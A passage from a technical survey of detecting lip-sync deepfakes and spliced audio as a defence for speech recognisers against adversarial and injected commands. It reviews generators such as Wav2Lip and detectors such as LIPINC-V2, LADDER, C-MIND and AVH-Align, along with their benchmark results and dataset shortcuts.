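$$P_{\text{sync}}=\frac{u\cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 because neither list contains negative numbers. The synchrony loss for a batch of $N$ generated pieces is

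$$E_{\text{sync}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log P^{\,i}_{\text{sync}}.$$

A generated mouth with a synchrony probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.1 adds 2.30, so correcting the worst mismatches reduces the sum most. The full training loss combines this term with the pixel error and a penalty for unrealistic faces, which Prajwal and colleagues added because training strongly for synchrony sometimes left the mouth slightly blurred.

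Wav2Lip, like the joint attack, relies on gradients passed through a frozen synchrony network. The joint attack uses them to change one clip, while Wav2Lip uses them to update its generator's parameters. Once trained, the generator can redraw faces to match speech, even for faces and voices that were not in its training data.

Prajwal and colleagues report that Wav2Lip's videos score almost as well as real ones on measures based on SyncNet. In their human evaluations, people preferred the results to those of earlier methods and to unsynchronised versions more than 90% of the time. They trained Wav2Lip against a network that was deeper than the original SyncNet and used different inputs and a different loss, yet the videos also score well on the original. A defender who uses a private variant of SyncNet therefore shouldn't rely on its secrecy to stop retalking.

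A high SyncNet score doesn't guarantee that the lips match the speech perfectly. The detector that Zong and colleagues built to find finer mismatches still classified 93% to 95% of Wav2Lip clips correctly.

### Which conflicts a new mouth removes

The effect of retalking depends on how the attacker has changed the sound. For example, a woman might say "call the nurse" when the attacker wants the transcript to read "open the door".

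| Attack | A listener hears | Transcript | Mouth | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb the sound | call the nurse | open the door | call the nurse | Transcript against mouth |
| Perturb the sound, redraw the mouth | call the nurse | open the door | open the door | Sound against mouth |
| Replace the sound | open the door | open the door | call the nurse | Both |
| Replace the sound, redraw the mouth | open the door | open the door | open the door | None |

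Adversarial audio is designed to sound like one thing and be transcribed as another, so the same lip movements can't match both. A defender who compares the lips with both the sound and the transcript should therefore find a mismatch whatever lip movements the attacker shows. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to fool a network used in these checks, for instance by changing pixels so that a lip reader outputs "open the door" while the mouth still looks like it is saying "call the nurse".

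Replacing the sound avoids the problem but gives up the main advantage of adversarial audio, which is that people nearby hear nothing wrong. A nurse who listens to the recording will hear a request to open the door. So the attack that passes both comparisons suits settings where nobody present knows what the speaker said.

### Faster generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent generators often use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. Their results look better than Wav2Lip's but take longer to produce. *From Inpainting to Editing* (2025) compared running times on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wav2Lip took about a second, LatentSync about 30 seconds, and a model of 14 billion parameters that animates a whole person from one image about half an hour. An attacker faking a recording can wait that long, but the slower models could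 not keep up with a live conversation.

Three systems removed most of the delay. *Lip Forcing* (2026) trained small models to imitate a 14-billion-parameter diffusion model. They redraw the mouth in an existing video chunk by chunk, with two noise-removal steps per chunk. Their training included a reward based on SyncNet, so the generator is again optimised partly for the synchrony measure. *ComplexSync* (2026) needs only one step and targets difficult scenes, such as those where the face is partly covered. *EfficientSync* (2026) warps real pixels from reference frames of the speaker instead of using diffusion.

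The last column of the table is calculated for video at 25 frames a second. The first and last rows come from the same comparison in *EfficientSync*. The other speeds come from separate tests, so small differences mean little.

| Generator | Reported frames per second | Computing time for one second of video |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSync | 4.39 | 5.7 seconds |
| *Lip Forcing*, smaller model | 31 | 0.8 seconds |
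| *ComplexSync* | over 70 | under 0.4 seconds |
| *EfficientSync* | 166 | 0.15 seconds |

Any generator with a time under one second in the last column can keep up with a live stream, but the viewer still sees the picture late because the generator has to wait for the sound and then process it. An attacker who controls both tracks can delay them together, and SyncNet would detect no offset. Memory is not much of a barrier either, since *EfficientSync* peaks at 718 MB, compared with 11.7 GB for LatentSync.

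Faster generation reduces synchrony somewhat. *EfficientSync* ranks in the middle of its comparison on SyncNet confidence, below the slower diffusion systems. Awkward views still cause failures. *LiveSync* (2026) shows example frames from several generators, some with side-facing or partly covered faces. Four systems, including LiveSync, produced an output for every example, while several others failed on at least one. Still frames can't show whether the mouths were in time with the sound.

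### Who can change the picture

Retalking and altering individual pixels in the digital frames both require control of the video before it reaches the check. Whether an attacker has that control depends on where the recording comes from.

Someone who edits a recording before uploading it fully controls both the audio and the video. So does an attacker on a video call, who can use virtual webcam software to feed in any frames. In these settings the video provides no independent evidence, and checking it only makes the attack more work to forge. Someone who tampers with a recording in transit can often alter both tracks too, because audio and video usually travel in the same file or stream.

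By contrast, an attacker who hides a loudspeaker in a living room can only play sound, because the device films the room with its own camera. To change the picture, the attacker would have to break into the device, and could then probably issue the command directly. The remaining option is to hold a screen in front of the camera and play a prepared video. The attacker would have to be in the room to do this, and defending against it requires a separate check that the camera is filming a person.

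The camera is therefore most useful against injected speech, where the attacker is least able to fake the video. For uploaded recordings and remote callers, the defender needs a way to tell a real mouth from a generated one.

### Looking for a synthetic mouth

All the evidence on this comes from deepfake detection, and none of it involves a speech recogniser under attack. The detectors are designed to distinguish filmed mouths from generated ones, and most of them do not use the audio.

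*Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2025) presents LIPINC-V2, a detector that looks for inconsistencies in the mouth across a video. In generated video, the teeth, tongue, colour and lip shape may differ between moments when they should match, as they would in a real person. The detector selects five consecutive frames in which the mouth is open, then finds three frames elsewhere in the video with the mouth open by a similar amount. A neural network takes these eight images and the differences between successive ones as input. During training, an extra loss pushes the measured similarity between frames towards 1 for real videos and towards 0 for fakes.

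The distant frames matter more than the neighbouring ones. Removing the distant frames lowered the AUC on the test set of five generators by 13%, while removing the neighbouring frames lowered it by 9%. A generator that draws each frame or chunk separately can produce video that looks smooth from one moment to the next but gives the speaker slightly different teeth ten seconds later.

Datta and colleagues trained the detector only on real videos and Wav2Lip fakes from the FakeAVCeleb dataset. The AUC was 0.99 on held-out videos of the same kind. It was 0.97 on both a Korean dataset and LipSyncTIMIT, a new set they made with five generators, two of them versions of Wav2Lip. The Korean result is encouraging for use across languages, but it covers only one language and lip-sync fakes from two generators.

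Heavy compression hurts detection more than the change of language does. On strongly compressed copies of LipSyncTIMIT, the AUC fell to 0.76. AVAD, an earlier detector that learns the normal relation between sound and lips from real videos alone, reached 0.81 on the same copies. This result is useful for the synchrony approach because it means retalked videos may still have an unusual relation between sound and mouth even when SyncNet gives them a high score. Some generators produce videos that score higher than real recordings, so a defender could also flag unusually high scores, though an attacker could then aim for an ordinary one.

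LIPINC-V2 also doesn't work on videos without visible lip movement, and Datta and colleagues warn that it may do poorly on very short videos, where it can't find enough similar frames. This matters for spoken commands because a phrase like "open the door" lasts about a second. An attacker may also redraw only that second within a longer genuine recording. Datta and colleagues tested partial fakes by joining real and fake segments and scoring the video one second at a time. They measured the overlap between the flagged and fake parts as a share of the time covered by either, where 1 is perfect. The overlap was 0.89 on the Korean videos and 0.75 on the set with five generators.

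Datta and colleagues also tried adding audio features to the detector, but its AUC on LipSyncTIMIT dropped from 0.97 to 0.63. They explain that many fakes combine a false picture with real audio, so the sound by itself gives no clue. The result suggests keeping mouth inspection and the synchrony check as separate tests. Mouth inspection won't catch spliced audio, where the mouth is real and only the sound is wrong.

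Two newer detectors look for other traces. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks for mismatches between lip and head movements. People move their heads as they speak, and retalking changes the lips but keeps the head movements that went with the original words. The paper reports an AUC above 0.97. *LoCC* (2026) redraws each mouth frame with a diffusion model trained on real mouths. In real videos the redrawn frames closely match the originals, while in fakes the differences between redrawn and original frames change inconsistently over time. *LoCC* can mark individual frames as fake, which would help when only one word has been altered.

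### Language, frame rate and false alarms

A detector that works in one language may fail in another, and BioLip is an example. *Modeling Biomechanical Constraint Violations for Language-Agnostic Lip-Sync Deepfake Detection* (2026) presented it as a detector based on physics. Its premise is that muscle and soft tissue limit how abruptly real lips can move and that generators don't enforce those limits, so fake lips jitter in any language. BioLip tracks 64 points on and around the lips and uses neither sound nor pixels in its decision. The fakes used to train it were in English. Its AUC was 0.905 on English test videos, 0.779 on Mandarin and 0.843 on PolyGlotFake, a dataset in seven languages.

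English did worst of the seven languages, at 0.700, while Spanish, French and Chinese all reached at least 0.88. The paper concluded that the generator behind those fakes moved lips more naturally in English. In a revised version, *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) found that frame rate also influenced the results. At 30 frames a second, a point on the lip moves less between frames than at 25, so the same speech looks smoother. In PolyGlotFake's Spanish, French and Chinese sections, real videos run at 30 frames a second more often than fakes do, which makes the real ones look smoother and easier to tell from the fakes. In English, the imbalance is reversed. Before correction, the AUC for each language had a correlation of 0.69 with this difference.

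Chen and Xu convert every track to 25 frames a second before measuring anything. They also dropped the assumption that fake lips always move too much. One generator in LipSyncTIMIT, IP-LAP, moves the mouth only 71% as much as real speakers do, and a detector trained on the size of the movement rates its fakes as more genuine than real videos. All five generators produce too much abrupt motion relative to the overall movement.

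In an invented example, one lip point passes through heights 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in seven frames, and another through 0, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 0. Both tracks contain the same heights in a different order, so the standard deviation of height is 1.03 in each. The frame-to-frame changes have a standard deviation of 1.00 in the first track and 1.73 in the second. LADDER compares the standard deviations of velocity, acceleration and jerk with that of position, and treats a high ratio as suspicious. It adds the resulting score to that of a small trained network.

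After the frame-rate correction, the languages still differ. The detector in this test had trained on FakeAVCeleb.

| Language | Share of real videos at 30 frames a second, minus the share of fakes (percentage points) | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|
| French | +36 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | +36 | 0.80 |
| Chinese | +33 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | +6 | 0.96 |
| English | −23 | 0.87 |
| Arabic | −52 | 0.81 |
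| Russian | −77 | 0.80 |

On LipSyncTIMIT, LADDER reaches 0.925 with light compression and 0.738 with heavy compression, slightly below LIPINC-V2's figures. Its advantage is that it resists blur. *Lips Are Lying*, a paper on another lip-sync detector, points out that attackers can blur away the visual traces of a generated mouth. Under strong blur, a standard image-based detector that Chen and Xu retrained fell from 0.917 to 0.579, while LADDER fell only from 0.921 to 0.883. LADDER is also light enough to run on a household device, since one processor core handles a second of video in 0.14 seconds.

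The false alarm rates are much worse. Chen and Xu set a threshold that should have flagged 1% of genuine videos, but on LipSyncTIMIT it flagged 21% with light compression and 35% with heavy compression. Across the seven languages, it flagged between 35% and 78%. The AUC doesn't reflect this because genuine and fake scores can shift together, which keeps their ranking reasonable but leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

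Recalibrating the threshold on twenty genuine videos from the new setting, with no fakes or labels, reduced the false alarm rate to at most 3.5%. A home device could collect that many videos from its owner, but this would be harder for a service that receives recordings from strangers. Recalibration also made LADDER miss more fakes. With the original threshold, it caught 84% of the lightly compressed fakes from the generator Diff2Lip, at a false alarm rate of 21%. When recalibrated to a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 22% of them. It caught none of the heavily compressed IP-LAP fakes.

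Neither Datta and colleagues nor Chen and Xu tested an attacker who optimises against their detector. Wav2Lip learned synchrony by training against a frozen SyncNet, and the same method would work here, since a generator can train just as easily against a frozen detector that inspects the mouth. Chen and Xu expect that a generator trained to avoid abrupt lip motion would weaken their signal. LADDER also uses only the positions of the lip points, so a pixel perturbation too small to move them would not change its score.

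## Spliced speech and regenerated mouths: the SyncSpeech tests of 2026

Detectors that look for a synthetic mouth can't catch spliced audio, because the mouth in the video is real. Zong and colleagues built a detector, C-MIND, to catch both spliced speech and regenerated mouths, and a dataset, SyncSpeech, to test it on. This is deepfake research and doesn't involve a speech recogniser, but the spliced clips resemble one attack on recognisers, in which a command plays while the camera shows somebody saying something else.

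### What SyncSpeech contains

The genuine clips come from LRS3, a collection of short excerpts from TED talks. To make each fake, Zong and colleagues replaced a clip's speech with different words from elsewhere in the collection, spoken by either the same person or someone else. In some fakes only the soundtrack changes, and in others Wav2Lip also redraws the mouth. Together, these choices make four kinds of fake.

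The same-speaker clips are a control. A detector that checked only whether the voice suited the face would do well on the different-speaker fakes and badly on these.

The training set has 20,000 genuine and 20,000 fake clips. The test set has 320 genuine clips and 320 of each kind of fake, half of them showing speakers who also appear in the training set. A further 627 fakes come from Video-Retalking, another program that redraws mouths. C-MIND was not trained on its output, so these clips test whether the detector works on fakes from an unfamiliar generator.

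Spliced speech resembles injected speech in that the audio contains words the visible mouth did not form, while the video is genuine. But Zong and colleagues removed the original soundtrack completely, whereas a microphone in a room would pick up the user's own voice along with the loudspeaker's. They put the replacement speech directly into the file, with no echo or room noise, and sped it up or slowed it down by as much as 20% where necessary to fit the clip, so the sound and mouth movement cover the same stretch of time. A command from a hidden loudspeaker would rarely match the timing of a user's speech so closely, which should make it easier to catch.

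The largest difference is that everyone in SyncSpeech is talking. Many injected commands would arrive while the user is silent or out of view. C-MIND was trained without such examples, and nobody has shown that it handles them, though a still mouth ought to be an easy case.

### Comparing first, summarising afterwards

C-MIND works on two-second clips. From the picture it takes a small greyscale crop of the mouth, 25 times a second. From the sound it takes the strength of 80 frequency bands, 100 times a second. Separate networks encode the two tracks, and the program converts their outputs to the same number of time steps. Each step then has one list of numbers for the sound and one of equal length for the mouth. C-MIND places these two lists end to end and adds two more, which it computes entry by entry. Where the sound list has the number $s$ and the mouth list has $m$, the four lists contain

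$$s,\qquad m,\qquad s\,m,\qquad |s-m|.$$

If the sound were represented by (2, −1) and the mouth by (2, 1), the product would be (4, −1) and the absolute difference (0, 2), so the first entries agree and the second conflict. A pooling layer condenses all the steps into one fixed-length summary, which a small classifier turns into a probability that the clip is fake.

The order of these operations matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sound in one clip alternates between loud and quiet over four frames (1, 0, 1, 0) and the mouth opens and closes in the same pattern. In a mismatched clip, the sound is the same but the mouth does the opposite (0, 1, 0, 1). Summarising each track separately makes the two clips look identical, because every track has an average of 0.5 and the same spread. The difference shows up when the tracks are compared frame by frame, since the absolute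 differences are all 0 in the first clip and all 1 in the second.

Zong and colleagues tested this by training several versions of the detector. The table shows the percentage of genuine clips each version accepted and the percentage of fakes it caught.

| Version | Genuine | Splice, other speaker | Splice, same speaker | Wav2Lip, other speaker | Wav2Lip, same speaker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
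| Mouth, each track summarised first | 93.1% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 83.4% | 82.2% | 0.741 |
| Mouth, frame by frame, lists only placed end to end | 99.4% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 0.989 |
| Mouth, frame by frame, with product and difference | 98.1% | 91.9% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 0.987 |
| The same, with pretrained encoders | 99.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 0.994 |
| Whole face, frame by frame, with product and difference | 45.9% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 0.530 |

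The version that summarised each track first flagged about 6% of the splices and 7% of the genuine clips, so it could not tell them apart. Keeping the frames raised detection to more than 90%. Adding the product and the difference helped much less, presumably because the later layers can learn their own comparison once they receive both lists for the same moment. It improved the results on Wav2Lip clips at the chosen threshold but slightly lowered the AUC.

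The first row is also a reason for caution about the Wav2Lip results. That version couldn't tell whether the sound matched the mouth, yet it caught more than 80% of the Wav2Lip clips. It can't have detected them from the sound, because the splices use the same kind of replacement speech, so it must have recognised something in how Wav2Lip draws or moves a mouth. The frame-by-frame versions could use the same clue, so their results on splices, where the mouth is real, are better evidence that they compare sound with lips.

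The whole-face result is harder to interpret. A picture of the face includes the mouth, so an AUC of 0.53 after 40,000 training clips looks more like a training failure than a measure of the information in faces. Zong and colleagues conclude instead that a full face dilutes the signal from the mouth.

### How well the best version did

The best version started from encoders that Zong and colleagues had already trained to verify speakers by voice and lip movement. Even so, speaker identity was not the main clue. C-MIND caught 306 of the 320 different-speaker splices and 307 of the same-speaker ones. On Wav2Lip clips the gap was a little wider, at 304 for different speakers and 299 for the same speaker.

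C-MIND wrongly flagged three of the 320 genuine clips, a false alarm rate of 0.9%. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%, and even a rate in the middle of that range would cause a busy device to regularly refuse genuine speech. C-MIND detected 99.4% of same-speaker splices for speakers in the training set and 92.5% for new speakers, but false alarms did not increase for new speakers.

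Changing the generator reduced detection more. C-MIND caught 519 of the 627 Video-Retalking clips (82.8%), missing about three times the share it had missed with Wav2Lip. This fits the suspicion that some of its success with Wav2Lip came from the way that program draws mouths, and Zong and colleagues acknowledge that generator-dependent mouth movement may contribute. Training a version only on genuine and spliced clips, then testing it on clips from both generators, would show how much the mismatch between sound and lips contributes by itself.

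Ten people aged 21 to 27, all with good English, judged clips from the five main groups. The next table compares their results with those of C-MIND and of SyncNet, which Zong and colleagues ran as a baseline. It averages the same-speaker and different-speaker versions.

| Clips judged correctly | People | C-MIND | SyncNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 91.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |
| Spliced audio | 87.5% | 95.8% | 79.1% |
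| Wav2Lip | 36.1% | 94.2% | 79.7% |
| Video-Retalking | not tested | 82.8% | 80.2% |

People noticed most of the splices but judged nearly two-thirds of the Wav2Lip clips to be real. The group was small and was judging strangers, and Zong and colleagues treat the comparison as background, not as proof that the detector outperforms people. Still, the results suggest that a person glancing at a video call could not be relied on to notice retalking.

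Some of the missing tests are important for speech recognition. Zong and colleagues say they did not test compression, changes of audio or video format, lower resolution or background noise. They also do not report accuracy by clip length, though their source clips range from about half a second to seven seconds and spoken commands are near the short end of that range.

The SyncSpeech tests also did not include any perturbation attack on a speech recogniser. C-MIND never receives a transcript, and adversarial audio still matches the speaker's lip movements, so the 96% result on spliced speech gives no reason to expect C-MIND to detect such an attack.

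### SyncNet's false alarms

The SyncNet baseline flagged about 80% of each kind of fake, only slightly more than the 74% of genuine clips it flagged (238 of 320).

A badly placed threshold could explain the false alarms. Zong and colleagues give neither the threshold nor an AUC for SyncNet, so the figures describe a single operating point. A more lenient threshold would accept more genuine clips, but also more fakes. If the scores of genuine and spliced clips followed bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier for the Imperial College results, these figures would correspond to an AUC of about 0.54. A threshold that rejected only 5% of genuine clips would then catch about 7% of splices, and no other threshold would make the baseline an effective detector.

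The baseline's detection rates are also odd. Spliced clips should get a synchronisation confidence near zero, while Wav2Lip's output usually scores about as well as real video, so a working SyncNet should flag far more splices than Wav2Lip clips at any threshold. But the baseline flagged 79.1% of the splices and 79.7% of the Wav2Lip clips. About one splice in five also passed a threshold that three-quarters of the genuine clips failed, although human observers could spot most splices unaided.

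So the threshold is probably not the whole explanation, and the set-up may have been at fault. SyncNet's score depends on how the face is cropped and how short clips are handled, and Zong and colleagues don't describe either for the baseline. Their average is also hard to interpret because it weights four groups of clips equally, one genuine and three fake. A program that flagged every clip as fake would therefore get 75%, more than SyncNet's 66%.

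This doesn't lower C-MIND's own scores, but it means the comparison can't show how much C-MIND improves on a properly working synchrony check, particularly for splices, which such a check should handle well.

### The silence at the start of a fake

C-MIND was trained on labelled fakes. A detector trained this way can use anything that distinguishes the fakes in its training set, including accidental traces of how they were made. Its test score will look excellent if the test set contains the same traces.

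Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning*, found an accidental cue in two of the most widely used audio-visual deepfake datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. The fake videos begin with a very brief silence, and the genuine ones generally don't. This difference alone separates most of the fakes from the genuine videos, so a detector could score highly by examining the first few hundredths of a second, without learning anything about lip movement.

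Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, broke the effect down by type of fake. In FakeAVCeleb, the silence appears wherever the voice is synthetic, regardless of the method used on the picture. They then trained a simple detector, SIMBA, and measured its AUC before and after trimming the silence from the test videos. In each test, they left the type of fake being tested out of the training set.

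Trimming hurt detection most on fakes that combine genuine video with a synthetic voice, the group most like spliced audio. One version of SIMBA scored an almost perfect 1.00 on these fakes before trimming and 0.54 after it. Another fell from 0.74 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The same two versions lost at most 0.10 on the Wav2Lip fakes, since the redrawn mouth provided another cue.

Klemt and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to start the training clips at random points in the video. Both of those versions had always trained on clips cut from the start. With random starting points, the first version scored 0.94 before trimming and 0.93 after it. Its score before trimming was lower than with the original clips, but more accurate, because the detector could no longer rely on the silence.

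The newer DeepSpeak v1 dataset has a milder form of the problem. Most of its videos, real and fake, begin with some silence, but the Wav2Lip and Video-Retalking clips are overrepresented among those with the shortest silences. Trimming lowered SIMBA's AUC on the Video-Retalking clips by up to 0.09, and random starting points again removed most of the loss.

*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts earlier findings of the opposite pattern in ASVspoof 2019, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech without video, where the genuine recordings have the longer silences at both ends. This would mislead a detector that had learned to treat opening silence as a sign of forgery. An attacker could also evade the detector simply by trimming the silence from the file.

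After training on FakeAVCeleb, C-MIND correctly classified 278 of 280 clips in a selected test group of speakers it had not seen. The silence could have helped if any of those fakes had synthetic voices, and Zong and colleagues do not report results with the silence trimmed.

SyncSpeech should avoid this problem, because its replacement speech consists of human recordings from the same collection as the genuine clips. It may have a different one, because Zong and colleagues changed the speed of some replacement speech but left the genuine soundtracks alone, and changing a recording's speed can leave audible traces. The version of C-MIND that summarised each track first was given the same altered speech and still couldn't pick out the splices, which is some reassurance. However, a network that examines every frame might find subtler traces. Putting some genuine soundtracks through the same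 processing, then restoring them to their original length, would show whether these traces affect the results.

### Training on real video alone

A detector trained only on genuine videos can't learn to associate silence at the start of a clip with fakes. Smeu and colleagues took this approach in AVH-Align, which learns how sound and picture normally fit together.

AVH-Align starts from AV-HuBERT, a network that had already learned from a large amount of video of people speaking. AV-HuBERT supplies one list of numbers for the sound and one for the lips at each video frame. A small additional network $\Phi$ gives every pair of lists a score for how well they match, and training pushes up the probability

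$$p(v_i\mid a_i)=\frac{\exp\Phi(a_i,v_i)}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp\Phi(a_i,v_k)},$$

where $a_i$ is the sound at frame $i$, $v_i$ is the picture at the same frame, and $N(i)$ is a group of nearby frames that includes $i$. If the true frame scores 3 and two neighbours score 1 each, the probability is about 0.79. If all three score the same, it is one in three. As with SyncNet, the wrong answers come from the same video at a slightly different time.

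To judge a new video, the program reverses the sign of the matching scores, so that a high number means a poor match. It then combines them with a formula that gives most weight to the worst frames, so it can flag an otherwise genuine recording because of one badly matched word.

In *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection* (Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested the reasoning behind this using a network with the structure of AV-HuBERT but random, untrained parameters. A detector built on this network should fail, because the network has learned nothing about speech or faces. The table shows the AUC for fakes in which both the sound and the picture are false. The detectors that used labels were trained on one of the two datasets and tested on the other.

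| Network supplying the features | Training of the detector | AV-Deepfake1M | FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Labelled real and fake videos | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Untrained | Matching sound to lips, real videos only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AV-HuBERT | Labelled real and fake videos | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AV-HuBERT | Matching sound to lips, real videos only | 0.87 | 0.96 |

With labels, even the untrained network reached 0.95 on a dataset that the detector had not trained on. Boldisor and colleagues suggest that it was using accidental clues that both datasets share, such as the opening silence. Testing on a second dataset therefore does not protect against a shortcut that is present in both. When the detector learned to match sound to lips on real videos, the untrained network fell to chance. Leaving out the fakes was not enough by itself to remove the advantage, though. When Boldisor and colleagues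 trained a detector on real videos to predict each frame's features from the earlier ones, the untrained network still reached 0.64 on AV-Deepfake1M and 0.75 on FakeAVCeleb.

AV-HuBERT scored lower with the matching method than with labelled fakes, by 0.10 on one dataset and 0.04 on the other. Some of that difference may come from what a detector can legitimately learn from fakes, and some from the silence. Training a detector on real video doesn't solve retalking either, because the detector has little to find when a generator reproduces the normal relation between sound and lips.

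Two more recent projects try a middle approach. *SAVe* (2026) trains only on genuine videos but alters parts of the face or mouth during training, which gives the detector examples of tampering that don't come from any particular generator. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) creates its own training fakes, which involve both sound and picture. Detectors of this kind would be natural to compare with C-MIND, and Zong and colleagues list as a limitation that their comparison leaves out the strongest recent self-supervised detectors.

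### From one dataset to another

The networks that supply these features are called self-supervised because they learn from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts. Boldisor and colleagues compared a range of these networks, covering sound, lips, whole faces and general images, with a very simple classifier on top. Many did well on the dataset used for training, but the researchers concluded in the original version of the paper that none generalised reliably across datasets.

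A revised version adds one more network and reports how detectors trained on AV-Deepfake1M performed on three other collections. Sound features scored 1.00 on FakeAVCeleb but 0.56 on AVLips, where the fakes have altered mouths and real voices. Lip features from BRAVEn, a network trained on speech and lip movement together, scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the same two collections.

Neither approach did well on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes in 52 languages that had circulated online. BRAVEn's lip features scored 0.76, and the sound features 0.59. Even with training on the collection itself, the best score was about 0.76, so unfamiliar material can't be the only obstacle. Boldisor and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the variety of real-world video, including recordings in which the sound or the face is missing part of the time. The test set also had only 70 genuine clips,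 compared with 507 fakes.

Learning from real video has shown some advantage in detecting fake voices paired with genuine pictures. Klemt and colleagues trained SIMBA on DeepSpeak v1 and tested it on FakeAVCeleb, where it struggled with these videos. AVAD, which had learned the timing of sound and lips from real videos in a third collection, did better. But on DeepSpeak v1, AVAD was competitive only when the voice was fake, and it was much worse at detecting Wav2Lip mouths with real voices than it was on FakeAVCeleb.

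C-MIND has not been tested this way. Zong and colleagues retrained it before trying it on FakeAVCeleb, and the Video-Retalking clips use the same LRS3 speakers and recordings as the rest of SyncSpeech. A device maker who installed the detector as published would be using it with new cameras, microphones and rooms, with no measurement of how many genuine commands it would refuse.

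## Comparing the transcript with the lips

SyncNet and C-MIND do not take a transcript as input, but a check designed for adversarial audio needs to compare the recogniser's output with a second text. One early detector obtained that second text from the same audio recording, without using video.

### Two texts from one recording

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, had the recogniser transcribe a whole recording and then only the first part of it, usually the first half. With genuine speech, the partial transcript should match the beginning of the full one. An attacker computes the perturbation for the whole recording, so cutting the recording short tends to break the effect.

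In one genuine clip, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats", and transcribing only the first half of the audio gave "then good bye said the raps". When an attack produced the transcript "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half alone gave "he goes cancer".

Yang and colleagues measured the disagreement by word error rate. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 0.930 on audiobook speech. One-second commands such as "yes" and "stop" contain too little speech to split, so Yang and colleagues did not try the method on a set of them, which leaves a serious gap for voice assistants.

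Yang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to pass the check. When the attacker knew where the detector would split the recording, the AUC fell to about 0.61. Picking the split at random raised it to 0.89, or to 0.79 against an attacker who had prepared for three different split points. They concluded that the random version was robust.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues got past the random version of the temporal dependency defence every time while still producing the exact target text. The median peak change to the sound rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 possible values, which makes the perturbation about 1 dB louder. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on a different audio defence, cites such work as showing that temporal dependency is ineffective.

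*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) exposed another weakness of the temporal check with a simpler attack, which removes faint components of the speech so that the recogniser makes mistakes, without aiming for any particular text. The check's AUC was 0.527, close to chance, even excluding attacked clips that produced no text. This is probably because the recogniser makes the same mistakes on part of a clip as on the whole clip, so the two texts agree.

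In both cases the detector compares two transcripts of audio that the attacker controls. Lip reading produces a transcript from the video instead.

### Adding a lip reader

Bohacek and Farid developed their comparison of audio and lip-read transcripts to detect deepfakes that alter only the mouth and jaw. They tested it on their own controlled dataset and on fakes found online, using clips of varying length and resolution, and report that the two transcripts differ significantly more in fakes than in authentic videos.

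Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fake Video Detection by Audio-Visual Consistency*, built a similar detector from publicly available recognisers. "Zero-shot" means the detector needs no fakes for training. The lip reader receives a 96-by-96-pixel crop of the mouth at 25 frames a second. The score is the word error rate of the lip-read text, with the audio transcript as the reference because speech recognition is more accurate than lip reading.

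They compared this score with two others. One comes from a network that detects whether the sound and lips are in sync, and the other measures the similarity between AV-HuBERT's features for the sound and for the lips. The table gives each score's AUC on deepfakes. All rows except the last use FakeAVCeleb.

| Type of fake | Transcript mismatch | Timing | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, cloned voice | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
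| Wav2Lip mouth, real voice | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FSGAN face swap, real voice | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| FaceSwap face swap, real voice | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Wav2Lip mouth, cloned voice | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Face swaps from DeepFakeTIMIT | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The low figure in the top row looks worrying because an attack on a speech recogniser also leaves the video real. Li and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the cloned voices, which the recogniser could transcribe accurately. That explanation works only if the clone speaks the same words as the original person, in which case the transcripts from the audio and the lips should match and comparing them can't reveal the fake. This test doesn't measure how well the comparison detects spliced audio with different words. The 0.99 for feature similarity may partly reflect the silence at the start of FakeAVCeleb's synthetic voices,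 since that score depends on the worst-matching few per cent of frames.

A swapped face should speak the original words, so the audio transcript and the lip reading should also agree for face swaps. *DiMoDif* suggests that swapped mouths sometimes move unnaturally and so cause lip-reading errors. If so, the detector is responding to errors caused by the altered mouth, which wouldn't occur with adversarial audio over an untouched video.

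Li and colleagues then blurred the video, added visual noise, changed the contrast and compressed it heavily, each at three strengths. The transcript check averaged an AUC of 0.89 over these tests. With background noise added to the audio, it averaged 0.82 and the results varied more. At the worst level the noise was 7.5 dB louder than the speech, so the speech recogniser was presumably making many of the errors. The timing score was steadier in background noise, at 0.85. Averaging all three scores gave 0.93 on degraded video and 0.88 on degraded sound.

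They did not vary the clip length or report a false alarm rate. They had only 50 genuine videos, from FakeAVCeleb, which is too few to measure a low rate reliably. A detector that raised no false alarms on 50 videos could still raise them on about 6% of genuine videos in general.

### What lip-reading errors cost

The best lip readers now reach an error rate of just under 17% on continuous speech, which is impressive for lip reading but poor for a security check on short commands.

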